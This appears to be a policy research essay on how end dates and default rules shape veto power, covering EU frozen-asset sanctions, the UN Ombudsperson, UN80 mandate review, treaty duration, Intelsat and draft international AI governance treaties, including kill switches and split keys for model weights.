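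### Hungary, Belgium and the courts

Kreilinger warned in December 2025 that Hungary might respond by vetoing whatever still needed unanimity. On 23 February 2026, Hungary blocked a change to the EU's long-term budget, which required unanimity, despite having agreed earlier. The change was needed for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that EU leaders had agreed on, financed by ordinary borrowing, with Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia exempt from the costs (Peters, Przetacznik and Maes (2026), in *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*).

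The timing fits Kreilinger's forecast, but Hungary's stated reason doesn't. Hungary was complaining about an interruption in Russian oil deliveries through Ukraine, and Orbán was also campaigning for re-election, which he lost on 12 April. Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) reports that the EU approved the loan, and new sanctions that Hungary and Slovakia had been holding up, on the day the oil reached the two countries again. Orbán had repeatedly blocked aid to Ukraine before anyone used Article 122 for the assets, so he might well have blocked the loan even without the December vote.

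Belgium is a better example of a state with blocking power that the formal rules didn't give it. It had no legal veto over the freeze or the plan to lend the frozen money, as the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* points out. But most of the money was in Brussels, and Belgium feared that it would have to repay Russia if the plan went wrong. It demanded unlimited guarantees from the other members and threatened to sue. Diplomats told Liboreiro that outvoting Belgium would be politically unsustainable, and the leaders chose ordinary borrowing instead.

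They have avoided the subject since. In August 2026 an EU official saw no interest in reopening it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026). In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that bringing the assets into talks on the 2028–2034 budget "would make the discussion impossible", and the Commission proposed another €45 billion loan instead (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). The budget requires unanimity, so any government that objected to using the assets could hold up the entire budget.

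Russia's central bank is also challenging the change of legal basis in court. *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (O'Kane, 2026) describes the case, T-150/26. The bank relies on property rights, access to justice and sovereign immunity, and argues that Article 215 of the same treaty required the Council to act unanimously. Article 215 itself provides for a qualified majority, but only after the governments have taken a foreign-policy decision, which normally requires unanimity.

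Some European lawyers with no sympathy for the bank share the underlying objection. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy, so the Council exceeded its powers by treating it as economic policy. The Commission replies that the war has plainly damaged the European economy. That is true, but it would also be true of many wars, and if such damage is enough, governments could move much of foreign policy beyond the national veto.

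In October 2026, the EU's General Court let twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief join the case on the Council's side, despite the bank's objections. Belgium is not among the twelve states listed in *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (RAPSI, 2026). The court had not ruled on the case by early December. Kreilinger thinks that even if the judges annul the regulation, they would probably keep its effects in place.

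In September, Hungary lost a separate case over its exclusion from a vote on spending profits from the frozen assets on arms for Ukraine, but that ruling does not settle the dispute over the freeze. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026) explains that the judges had no jurisdiction over such political choices in foreign policy. The Council will find it harder to use lack of jurisdiction as a defence against the bank, because it based the new freeze on economic powers.

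### The Ombudsperson and the UN blacklist

The Security Council keeps a list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and, since 2015, Islamic State. All UN members must freeze the assets of those on the list and stop listed individuals from travelling. A committee of the fifteen Council members runs the list by consensus. Before 2011, any one of them, including the elected members, could therefore use a reverse veto to keep a name on the list indefinitely.

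Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen, was put on the UN Security Council's al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions list in 2006. Canada asked the sanctions committee to remove him in 2007, and the committee refused. In December 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine such requests, but at first the Ombudsperson could only report on them. Resolution 1989 of June 2011 let the Ombudsperson make recommendations and reversed the default. Removal had required the committee's consensus, but now a person whom the Ombudsperson recommended removing would come off the list unless the committee agreed by consensus to keep them on it or the Council decided to do so. Abdelrazik was removed that November.

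The procedure has the following steps:

1. The listed person or group sends a request to the Ombudsperson, who spends four months collecting information from governments and UN bodies, with a possible extension of two months.
2. The Ombudsperson then has two months, which can also be extended by two, to question the petitioner and write a report with a recommendation.
3. If the Ombudsperson advises keeping the name, it stays on the list, though any committee member can still propose removing it under the ordinary consensus rule.
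4. If the advice is to remove the name, the sanctions on it end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them.
5. If the members disagree, any one of them can have the case sent to the Security Council within those 60 days. The sanctions then continue until the Council decides.

The last step lets a permanent member recover its veto by referring the case and then voting against removal. But it would have to do this openly, against the written advice of an independent official. By 2024 no member had referred a case, and the committee had never agreed to override a recommendation.

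By then the office had completed 108 cases, 102 of which had gone through the whole process to a committee decision (United Nations, 2024). Of these 102 requests, 71 (70%) succeeded and 31 failed. By comparison, between 2008 and 2010 the committee reviewed all 488 names then on its list and removed 45 (9%).

The two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier review covered everyone, including people nobody wanted to defend, while people with strong cases are more likely to petition. The Ombudsperson also gave the committee facts it had lacked, which may account for some of the removals. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN list, largely because he had no chance to answer the case against him. With such outside pressure growing, governments that wanted the list to survive had reason to remove weak entries regardless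 of the new rule. Abdelrazik's case is better evidence than the totals, though his petition involved a new investigation as well as a new rule.

The number of full reports the office sends the committee has fallen from about eight a year to between four and five, perhaps because many of the strongest petitioners have already left the list. The office had sent 93 by December 2021, according to the United Nations (2021), and twelve more by the 2024 report.

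The Council has not extended the reverse-consensus rule to its other sanctions lists. People on those lists can ask a UN office to forward their request for removal, but a committee member can still block it.

### Where members turned next

In all three institutions, the new default took blocking power from the members that had used it or might have. The evidence is more mixed on whether those members then look for another decision that needs their consent. The WTO case is good evidence that they do, since the United States said openly that it was refusing appointments because of the rulings. The Iran case also fits, because Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions after the snapback and obstructed monitoring of the sanctions instead. Hungary's behaviour in 2026 is ambiguous.

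The Ombudsperson is the main counterexample so far. The office was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, which stopped new recommendations, but there is no good evidence that a government caused the vacancy to keep names on the list. Lower stakes may partly explain the difference from the WTO. A single removal rarely matters much to a great power, and if one does, it can refer the case to the Council. The United States had no similar option at the WTO, where it faced repeated rulings on its own trade laws.

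Any of the five permanent members can also veto the renewal of the Ombudsperson's mandate, which currently ends in June 2027. Without an Ombudsperson there would be no recommendations, and listed people would again need the consent of all fifteen members to be delisted.

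## How many mandates have end dates

In 2025 the Secretary-General counted the UN's active mandates for a reform programme called UN80. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2025) reports that more than 85% of them have no instructions on review or termination. This suggests that nearly everything the UN does is open-ended, although the figure is not as simple to interpret as it looks.

### What the 85% measures

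Since 1946, the General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and their subsidiary bodies have assigned work to the UN through more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements. The Secretary-General counted a text as active if a UN department had cited it in the latest budget documents to justify its spending. Nearly 4,000 met that test. Roughly 3,400 of these had no instructions for reviewing or ending the work, and at most about 600 had some.

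The 600 include both texts that expire and texts that only provide for a review, so the share with an end date must be lower than 15%. The Secretary-General did not give that share separately.

The count also has limits. It counts documents, each of which may contain one instruction or dozens. About 50 of the departments' citations were to mandates that looked inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, which had a 2015 deadline. The count mostly excludes bodies with their own governing assemblies and budgets, such as the World Health Organization. Some texts hardly need an end date, because a request for a single report is complete once the report is delivered.

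A count of mandates in force also overstates how often drafters leave out end dates. Suppose members adopt 100 mandates a year, of which 50 expire after one year and 50 are open-ended and last twenty years. From the twentieth year on, 1,000 open-ended mandates and 50 expiring ones will be in force, so 95% of the total will be open-ended even though only half of new mandates are.

Eugene Chen argues in casquebleu's *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* (2025) that open-ended mandates need no pruning, because newer decisions replace them. Most existing mandate documents are less than ten years old, but the tasks they set are often older. Since 2010, more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have been very or extremely similar to the previous version, and in 2024 the Assembly was still passing resolutions on more than 30% of its subjects from 1990.

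Chen is more persuasive about the politics. Every mandate has supporters among governments and in the departments that depend on it, and UN members abandoned their last big review in 2008 largely for that reason. Still, over the past decade they discontinued more than 50 committees and similar bodies, while creating more than 60.

### Resolution 80/251

The Secretary-General proposed putting expiry clauses in new resolutions, which the General Assembly had already recommended in an earlier resolution. On 31 March 2026, the Assembly responded by adopting a weaker text, Resolution 80/251, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026). It passed by 168 votes to 4 after Russia, its main opponent, called for a vote, according to ISHR's *UN80*.

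In paragraph 13, members agree to put review clauses "in all new and renewing mandates", and the Assembly encourages reviews every three to five years. Paragraph 5 commits them to including "mandate retirement clauses", the Assembly's term for provisions on ending a mandate, but only "as appropriate". The people negotiating each resolution decide what is appropriate, so nobody can easily show that leaving out an end date breaks the commitment. The Assembly can only call on the Security Council to follow the same approach.

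Paragraph 20 keeps the existing default, under which a mandate remains valid until it is fully implemented or expires under its own terms, unless members decide otherwise. The phrase "fully implemented" could revive the argument between Britain and the African states over Rhodesia about who decides when a measure has achieved its purpose. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to identify mandates that appear finished, but left the decision to members.

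The 85% figure counts only mandates with no instructions on either review or ending. If members keep their promise on review clauses, it will fall substantially, and it could reach zero without any more mandates ending by default.

The Assembly also set up a working group, open to all members, to supply the details by 30 April 2027. These were its main deadlines for 2026:

| Deadline | Task | Progress |
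|---|---|---|
| End of May | Write templates and model clauses for review and retirement | Met on 29 May |
| End of July | Consider which of the Secretary-General's regular reports to combine or issue less often | Met on 16 July |
| End of August | Develop criteria for renewing or retiring Assembly mandates, and a method for reviewing existing ones | Co-chairs promised a text by the end of July, for discussion in September |
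| Mid-December | Explore joint reviews of related mandates | Not yet due in early December |

The August deadline is the one that may not have been met. At the July meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review*, the co-chairs said that issuing their own text early would satisfy it. They also accepted that the work could not be finished until the Secretary-General's remaining reports arrived. At the start of October, the United Nations list of the group's meetings still showed none after 16 July, so members had apparently not held the promised discussion.

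The United Nations produced *AHWG Templates and Model Clauses* (2026) for the May deadline. While the clauses were still in draft, the European Union asked in its *EU Statement* (2026) for both the review and the retirement clauses to use the phrase "to continue, modify, or retire the mandate". It also asked for the standard review clause to name the session at which the Assembly would decide.

That wording would make it harder to forget a mandate, but it would not be a sunset clause. If the Assembly could not agree at the named session, the mandate would stay in force under paragraph 20.

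### End dates without a veto

Human rights groups lobbied against standard end dates while members were negotiating the resolution. In the *Joint NGO Submission*, the International Service for Human Rights and eleven other organisations argued that an inquiry into abuses should last as long as the abuses and their causes do. Governments under investigation often refuse to cooperate, and the groups did not want members to treat that refusal as a failure of the inquiry. They also warned against requiring consensus for renewal, because that could give the government under investigation a veto.

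The groups wanted members to renew mandates at longer intervals, not to make them permanent. This would give a hostile government fewer chances to organise against a mandate.

The European Union made the opposing case in June, saying that members create mandates "to achieve agreed objectives, not to exist indefinitely", according to a United Nations transcript. Defenders of the resolution can add that "as appropriate" lets drafters leave out an end date where it would do harm. The resolution also exempts some existing mandates from review, including those that set universal norms or concern political situations affecting international peace. But those exemptions don't cover the clauses in new mandates, so the groups will have to argue their case each time.

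According to the United Nations, the least developed countries told the working group that members should fund an underfunded mandate rather than retire it. Pakistan wanted mandates to be retired only as a last resort, and only if their own sponsors initiated it.

No state has a veto in the Assembly, so none has the power there that Russia had over aid to Syria. The Assembly decides important questions by two thirds of the members voting, and most others by simple majority. If all 193 members vote on a question that needs two thirds, 65 can block the renewal of a mandate with an end date or the repeal of one without. Under simple majority, the default matters mainly when the vote is tied or nobody wants to propose anything.

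In October 2021, for example, the Human Rights Council, which has 47 members and also no veto, refused to renew its expert inquiry into the war in Yemen, by 21 votes to 18 with seven abstentions. Saudi Arabia, whose air strikes the experts had investigated, had lobbied against the renewal. If the inquiry had had no end date, the same 21 governments could in theory have voted to close it. But one of them would have had to propose shutting down a war crimes investigation, and some of the others might have abstained.

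### Treaties

End dates are much more common in treaties. Barbara Koremenos tested the theory of duration as insurance in her 2005 article, using a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series on economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half had a limited duration. States were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were unsure how its benefits would be divided, as the theory predicts. Human rights agreements, which mostly set standards that governments don't expect to renegotiate, were less likely to have an end date than economic ones.

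Random sampling is a strength because scholars tend to study famous treaties. But the sample leaves out agreements that states never registered with the UN, and a minor loan agreement counts as much as a major arms treaty.

A majority can repeal an Assembly mandate at any time, but ending a treaty normally requires every party's consent. Negotiators therefore have more reason to put an end date in a treaty, which may explain part of the gap between the two counts.

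A treaty with a limited term may continue after that term ends. Many investment treaties run for ten years and then continue until one party gives notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had an initial term of 25 years because West Germany and Italy, among others, would not accept the permanent treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. But when the term ended, the parties could only choose whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The choice required a majority, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote.

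States can also protect themselves with an exit clause. Koremenos and Allison Nau examined these clauses in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), including how much notice a departing state must give. The periods vary a good deal between well-known agreements:

| Agreement | Notice needed to withdraw |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Agreement establishing the WTO | 6 months |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court | 1 year |
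| Constitution of the International Labour Organization | 2 years |

A state that wants to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty must also explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A long notice period gives an organisation with staff and a budget time to adjust, while a short one suits states that fear a sudden threat to their security. A shared laboratory for a dangerous technology would need time to adjust to a departure, but its members would also want to be able to leave quickly.

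### How often members renew

The Security Council usually renews mandates that have end dates. It has renewed the mandates of just two forces, in Cyprus and on the Golan Heights, roughly two hundred times in total, compared with a dozen or so vetoes of renewals in the cases described earlier. The Secretary-General's report mentions "inertia", a tendency to renew by default even when a mandate has clear instructions for review.

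A renewal rate can still be misleading. The Council renewed the mandate for aid across Syria's borders ten of the eleven times it came up for renewal, a success rate of 91%, but the number of permitted crossings fell from four to one over that period. The 2025 resolution on the force in Lebanon would also count as a renewal, although it set the date for closing the force. The arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea would count as a failure, although the Council let it lapse after a peace agreement.

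American states have tried end dates on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within five years. About a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and rarely led to an agency's closure.

Texas kept its law, which closes most state agencies unless the legislature renews them, usually every twelve years. The law covers about 130 agencies, so four rounds of review amount to about five hundred decisions. The legislature has abolished roughly forty agencies and moved the work of about fifty more elsewhere. On these rough figures, fewer than one review in ten ended an agency and its work. The reviews have had more effect on how agencies operate, since the legislature often rewrites an agency's rules when renewing it.

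Hold-up also happens in US state legislatures. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presided over the Texas Senate, held back a bill to renew the state medical board and several other licensing boards because he wanted a special session to pass unrelated laws on property taxes and public toilets. He got the session, and the legislature renewed the boards, but neither law passed.

### Why survival rates don't measure the clause

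Members are more likely to insist on an end date when they already doubt a mandate, and a mandate they doubt is more likely to end early under any rule. Any difference in how long mandates last with and without end dates therefore can't be attributed to the end dates alone.

Suppose there are 100 popular mandates, of which 90% last ten years, and 100 doubtful ones, of which 40% do. Assume an end date has no effect on survival. Members put end dates on 20 of the popular mandates and 80 of the doubtful ones.

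| | Popular | Doubtful | Survive ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an end date | 20 | 80 | 50 of 100 |
| Without an end date | 80 | 20 | 80 of 100 |

A researcher who compared the two rows would find a gap of 30 percentage points and might attribute it to the end dates, even though they had no effect.

The bias can also run the other way. The Council renews many peacekeeping missions routinely, so members may accept end dates there because they expect no trouble, which would make end dates look harmless. Some mandates, probably including the Syrian chemical weapons investigation, were created only because a hesitant state got an end date. A table of survival rates omits mandates that members never created, so it would not show this effect.

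Counting the open-ended mandates still in force also overstates how active they are. The UN mission in Kosovo would be included, although it stopped governing Kosovo long ago.

A fairer test needs a rule that applies to a whole class of mandates, whatever their drafters think of them. The Texas law comes close, since it covers both popular and unpopular agencies. Resolution 80/251 could provide another test for review clauses. Members promised to put them in every new mandate, so researchers could compare mandates adopted shortly before and after March 2026. The resolution will be much less useful for testing end dates, because the Assembly asked for retirement clauses only "as appropriate", which left drafters free to attach them to the mandates they already doubt.

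## What drafts for joint AI bodies say about duration, and who could block

The published drafts that deal with duration come from researchers, not governments, and three are specific enough to compare. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project in which nine governments would build AGI together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty that limits AI training should end.

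| | Forethought | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build AGI jointly and restrict large training runs elsewhere | Prevent superintelligence | Cap the computing power used to train AI |
| Term | Interim, with definitive terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner | Unlimited | Five years |
| If members cannot agree on what comes next | Not stated | The treaty continues | It ends, unless they agree to extend it by two years |
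| Who decides | Members, with votes weighted by investment | The United States and China, by consensus | All parties, or a subset chosen in advance |
| Review | None stated | Every three years | A new organisation proposes conditions for loosening the cap |
| Notice to withdraw | Not stated | 12 months | 4 months |

These are early texts. Forethought, a research group, describes its draft as work in progress and reports in a footnote that it has growing doubts about whether an international project is desirable at all. Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI assume the limits will end one day, but that researchers have paid little attention to how. Older treaties offer limited help. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job.

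### Intelsat's interim terms

Forethought modelled its body on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat also began with an interim agreement, which its members later replaced, so it is a precedent for governments promising to settle the permanent terms later.

In 1964 the United States led in satellite technology and wanted to move quickly. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), US allies accepted terms that favoured the United States in return for a commitment to renegotiate. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology.

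The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the full terms. Members voted in proportion to their share of the costs. The American share was about 60% at first, and the rules kept it above half however many countries joined. COMSAT, a private company created under an act of Congress, was the American member and also managed the satellites.

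Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellites, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. The United States held 60.1 of the 100 votes, so these decisions needed 72.6. The United States could block any of them, because the other members together had only 39.9 votes. Other members could also block a decision if they held more than 27.4 votes between them. For some urgent decisions, the margin fell to 8.5 votes after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5, so with their support the United States could then pass these decisions without the Europeans.

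Article IX set a timetable for the permanent terms. A committee of members had to report by January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and members would aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. But under Article XV the interim agreement stayed in force until the new one took effect, so if the talks had failed, the United States would have kept its majority and COMSAT would have gone on running the system.

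The other members had some protection. The permanent terms had to safeguard their investments and give every party a chance to influence general policy. Any member could also leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed.

### How the United States gave up its majority

Abbott Washburn, who chaired the later stages of the negotiations, said that the first head of the American delegation had expected to finish in one conference (Seavey 1985, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*). The talks took 27 months, and the Americans gave way on the main points even though the default favoured them throughout.

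The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped each board member's votes at 40%, whatever its investment. COMSAT kept most of the management under a contract for six more years, then Intelsat's own staff took over. The agreement also let members set up regional satellite systems, which the United States had opposed, after consulting the other members.

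The board could now overrule its largest member. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States alone could block a decision by the first route but not by the second. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could outvote it, so it needed three allies to block a decision. Similarly, 85% of the member states could approve an amendment to the agreement, regardless of how much they had invested. These rules resemble Caron's modified voting clause because they let a very large majority act against the most powerful member.

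Washburn thought COMSAT compromised because its managers saw that the organisation had to change. Intelsat grew from 69 members to 79 during the talks, and the newer members didn't want one country to run it. Washburn led the American delegation and may have been generous to his own side, but the concessions are in the treaty. Forethought's history suggests another motive. The United States had chosen an international system partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system its members resented would not have won them over.

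The default still mattered at the end, because the interim terms would continue if members missed the deadline for approving the new agreement. Two-thirds of the interim members, holding two-thirds of the investment, had to approve it within eighteen months of its opening for signature in August 1971. The United States alone could have kept the interim terms in force by refusing to ratify, and so could any 27 of the 79 members. According to the United Nations (1981), the agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years after the target and eight days before the deadline.

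A single small member did not have the same power. *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II* (English, 1969) circulated a proposed American position that the new terms could take effect without members that refused to join the permanent agreement, provided those members received a fair financial settlement. If every member's signature had been required, one government could have demanded almost anything in return for signing.

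Intelsat shows that a dominant member may give up favourable interim terms if it needs the others' goodwill. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, mainly because of chips, and that this dependence would give the allies more leverage. But the stakes are much higher, and a government that expects AGI to decide the balance of power may be less willing to give up its majority.

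### An interim body without a fallback

Forethought's draft promises definitive terms, as Intelsat's agreement did, but has no equivalent of Article XV. The draft doesn't specify whether the interim body would continue or end if, say, AGI arrived in 2032 and the members still disagreed in 2037.

If the parties missed the deadline for negotiating a new treaty, the old one would probably remain in force. The deadline is not obviously a provision for ending the old treaty, so under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention all the parties would probably have to agree to end it. A government that wanted to leave could argue that "interim" must mean something and that nobody had agreed to be bound indefinitely. Its case would be weaker, but strong enough for a long dispute. The founders could avoid that dispute by adding one sentence to the treaty, as Intelsat's founders did.

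The start of the five-year period could also cause trouble. Under the draft, AGI has arrived when AI can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, at any level of expertise. If necessary, a committee of experts will decide when this has happened. The draft doesn't specify who appoints them. Appointments are not on its list of major decisions, so an ordinary majority would be enough to appoint them, and the United States would have one by itself.

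This matters because the definition is so demanding that AI could transform the economy without meeting it, for example if robots were still worse than human plumbers. A government that liked the interim terms could then argue that the five years had not begun. The 2045 date limits the delay, but 2045 is still far away given how fast AI is changing.

### Who could block Forethought's body

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. States that keep to the rules on training would receive 10%. The remaining 23% would go to later buyers. Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies that buy shares would get no votes.

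Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty in the appendix does not.

Forethought does not work out who could block a closure or a renewal. The table shows a separate calculation based on Forethought's proposed shares, which assumes that closure and renewal would both be major decisions and that unsold shares don't count.

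| Rule | Votes in use | US share | Can the US decide alone? | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, all shares sold to governments | 100 | 52% | No | The US; any four founders; other members with more than 33.3 votes |
| Main text, before the 23% is sold | 77 | 67.5% | No | The US; any four founders |
| Appendix, all shares sold to governments | 100 | 52% | No | The US; other members with more than 33.3 votes |
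| Appendix, before the 23% is sold | 77 | 67.5% | Yes | Only the US |

The same groups can block closure if the body is open-ended, and renewal if it has a sunset clause.

The United States can therefore always do both, and any four founders can too under the main text. The proposed founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to making chips. The four chip countries have just enough votes to block, and the five English-speaking countries need at least one chip country to pass anything. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally, any four of them would have only 7.5% of the votes.

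The appendix is much more favourable to the United States. As long as no more than 78 votes are in use, its 52 votes are at least two-thirds of the total, enough to decide by itself whether the body continues. The 77 votes in the table include the 10% for states in good standing, although the draft doesn't make clear whether those states would vote. If they do, the United States loses sole control once governments buy more than one of the 23 percentage points on offer, or more than eleven if they don't. Shares sold to companies make no difference, so the United States could keep sole control even if companies bought all 23%.

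The draft may not treat closure or renewal as a major decision. Its appendix lists treaty amendments as major decisions, and extending an end date would probably count as an amendment, but a vote to close the body under an existing clause might not. If the decision is not major, the United States could make it with its ordinary majority, and neither the other founders nor the choice of default would restrain it.

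A default rule would therefore protect the smaller founders only if the treaty also listed closure and renewal as major decisions and kept the founders' test. Even then, the United States could block closure or renewal.

### A council of two

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has a simpler voting rule. Its Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and both must approve any decision to act. Because the treaty has unlimited duration, either government can keep the limits in force against the wishes of every other country, whereas with a sunset clause either could end them by blocking renewal.

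Other states can join the treaty and suggest amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them, and they take effect once it agrees. A review conference meets every three years, but the treaty continues whatever the conference concludes. The Council can expand, but as long as it decides by consensus, each new member would add another veto.

Caron's remedy can't work in a council of two, because either both governments must agree to lift the limits or one can lift them alone. A supermajority rule would need more members, and the first two would have to agree to admit them.

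Withdrawal is also difficult. A state may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but during the twelve months' notice it must hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other states may still act against it, by force as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues make leaving this hard because one departure could restart the race. This strengthens the reverse veto, because withdrawal isn't a realistic way for a government to escape limits it can't end.

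Some parts of the treaty lapse by default. In an emergency, the Director-General of its technical body can tighten the limits immediately, for example by lowering the amount of computing power that developers may use. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so either government can end it by withholding approval. This guards against an overzealous official, but it would also let one government remove a restriction that new evidence had shown to be necessary.

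The treaty also needs regular agreement to function. The Council has to adopt the budget and appoint a Director-General every four years, and either member can refuse. If one did, the limits would stay in force, but there might be nobody left to run the inspections. The WTO's appeals body and the UN panel on North Korea both stopped working because one member refused its agreement.

### Ending after five years

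Finke proposes a five-year cap on training. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it, covering dangers such as catastrophic misuse and AI that escapes human control. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. The wording leaves some doubt about what happens if they can't agree on that either, but Finke also writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", which suggests it would lapse.

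Finke assumes that China and all the NATO members would sign. If an extension needed everyone's consent, any of these 33 states could end the cap by refusing. To avoid this, Finke suggests naming in advance a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. That would also make it harder for one small state to demand something in return for its consent.

Finke's treaty sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months so that members can respond before a country outside the treaty overtakes them. Finke estimated how long that would take from the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months to allow time to make a departing state's chips harmless. A state that gave four months' notice under Finke's treaty would probably leave with all its chips.

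A fixed cap can also lose much of its effect before it expires. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would achieve what would have required 243 times as much computing power at the start. Their treaty therefore also restricts research on better methods. Finke accepts that AI would continue to improve under a cap on computing power alone.

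The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the older treaties in Finke's survey, gave each member even more power than a sunset clause does. It limited the size of warships, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice near the end of its initial term of about fourteen years. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended for all parties two years later.

### Kill switches, split keys and chip licences

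A formal vote may matter less than control of the machines. Forethought and Scher et al. both discuss technical controls that would give governments a physical veto, and each control has its own default.

| Control | If nobody acts | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch that every founder can use | The chips keep running | Any one founder |
| Key split among nine founders, with six parts needed | The model stays locked | Any four founders |
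| Chip licence that two governments must renew | The chips stop when the licence expires | Either government |

Forethought would put kill switches in the project's data centres and give the leaders of every founding member access to them. This is meant to prevent the United States, which would host half of the computing power, from seizing the project once it had AGI. But if each founder can use the switches alone, the project continues only as long as all nine governments tolerate it, whatever default the treaty contains. New Zealand, for example, could stop a project that the other eight had just voted to renew.

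Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the chips were divided in proportion to equity, the eight smaller founders could together destroy 15% of them, which would be expensive but wouldn't stop the project.

Forethought also proposes encrypting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so that nobody can use them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. It suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. With nine founders and a threshold of six, it works as follows:

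1. The key is a number, *k*. A computer picks five other numbers at random and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵.
2. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Founder 1 gets *f*(1), founder 2 gets *f*(2), and so on.
3. Any six points determine the whole curve, and *f*(0) is the key.
4. Five points fit some curve for every possible key, so five founders working together learn nothing about it.

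This protects the smaller founders better than the voting rule in the appendix. The United States might have enough votes on its own to release the weights, but it would still need five other governments to unlock them. But once six founders have unlocked the model, whoever runs it has a usable copy and no longer needs their consent. And if four founders destroy their parts of the key, the remaining five can never recover it, so a refusal to renew could destroy the model unless another copy exists.

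Scher and colleagues leave such devices out of their draft but describe several that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. Alternatively, new chips could have hardware locks that need continuing approval from several governments, so a country's chips would shut down if it left the treaty. The main difference is that if communication breaks down, chips with these locks stop by themselves, while chips with a kill switch keep running until somebody uses it.

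A treaty and its chip licences could have opposite effects when they expire. If a treaty that limits AI training lapses, states are free to train whatever they like, but if the licences lapse on the same day, nobody can train anything on those chips. Negotiators who combined a five-year treaty with a licensing system would need to decide whether the chips unlock or stop working when the treaty ends, since this could matter more than the legal default.

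A founder can use these controls to stop the chips or keep a model locked, but not to force the others to continue, for example by paying for another year of work. The controls therefore strengthen members that want to end a joint project and those that want to preserve a ban on training.

### Arguments for continuing by default

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough and that governments should prepare for one lasting decades. They also think a treaty that allows a long halt does little harm if the problem turns out to be easier, because leaders can always lift the limits early. That is too optimistic under their own voting rule, because the limits would stay if the United States decided that AI had become safe and China did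 not.

Finke gives two reasons to worry about a known end date. Developers who expect the treaty to lapse can spend its final years preparing to expand, which makes the limits harder to enforce. Companies also know exactly when to lobby. Any end date would create both problems, but they are worse when the prize is a lead in AI.

For a body that builds AGI, the strongest objection to expiry is that the mandate could end just as AI starts to improve very quickly. Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that its members can slow down at that point, and thinks that even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. If the mandate lapsed then, the restrictions on outside training would lapse too, and the members would become competitors with the same knowledge and much the same models.

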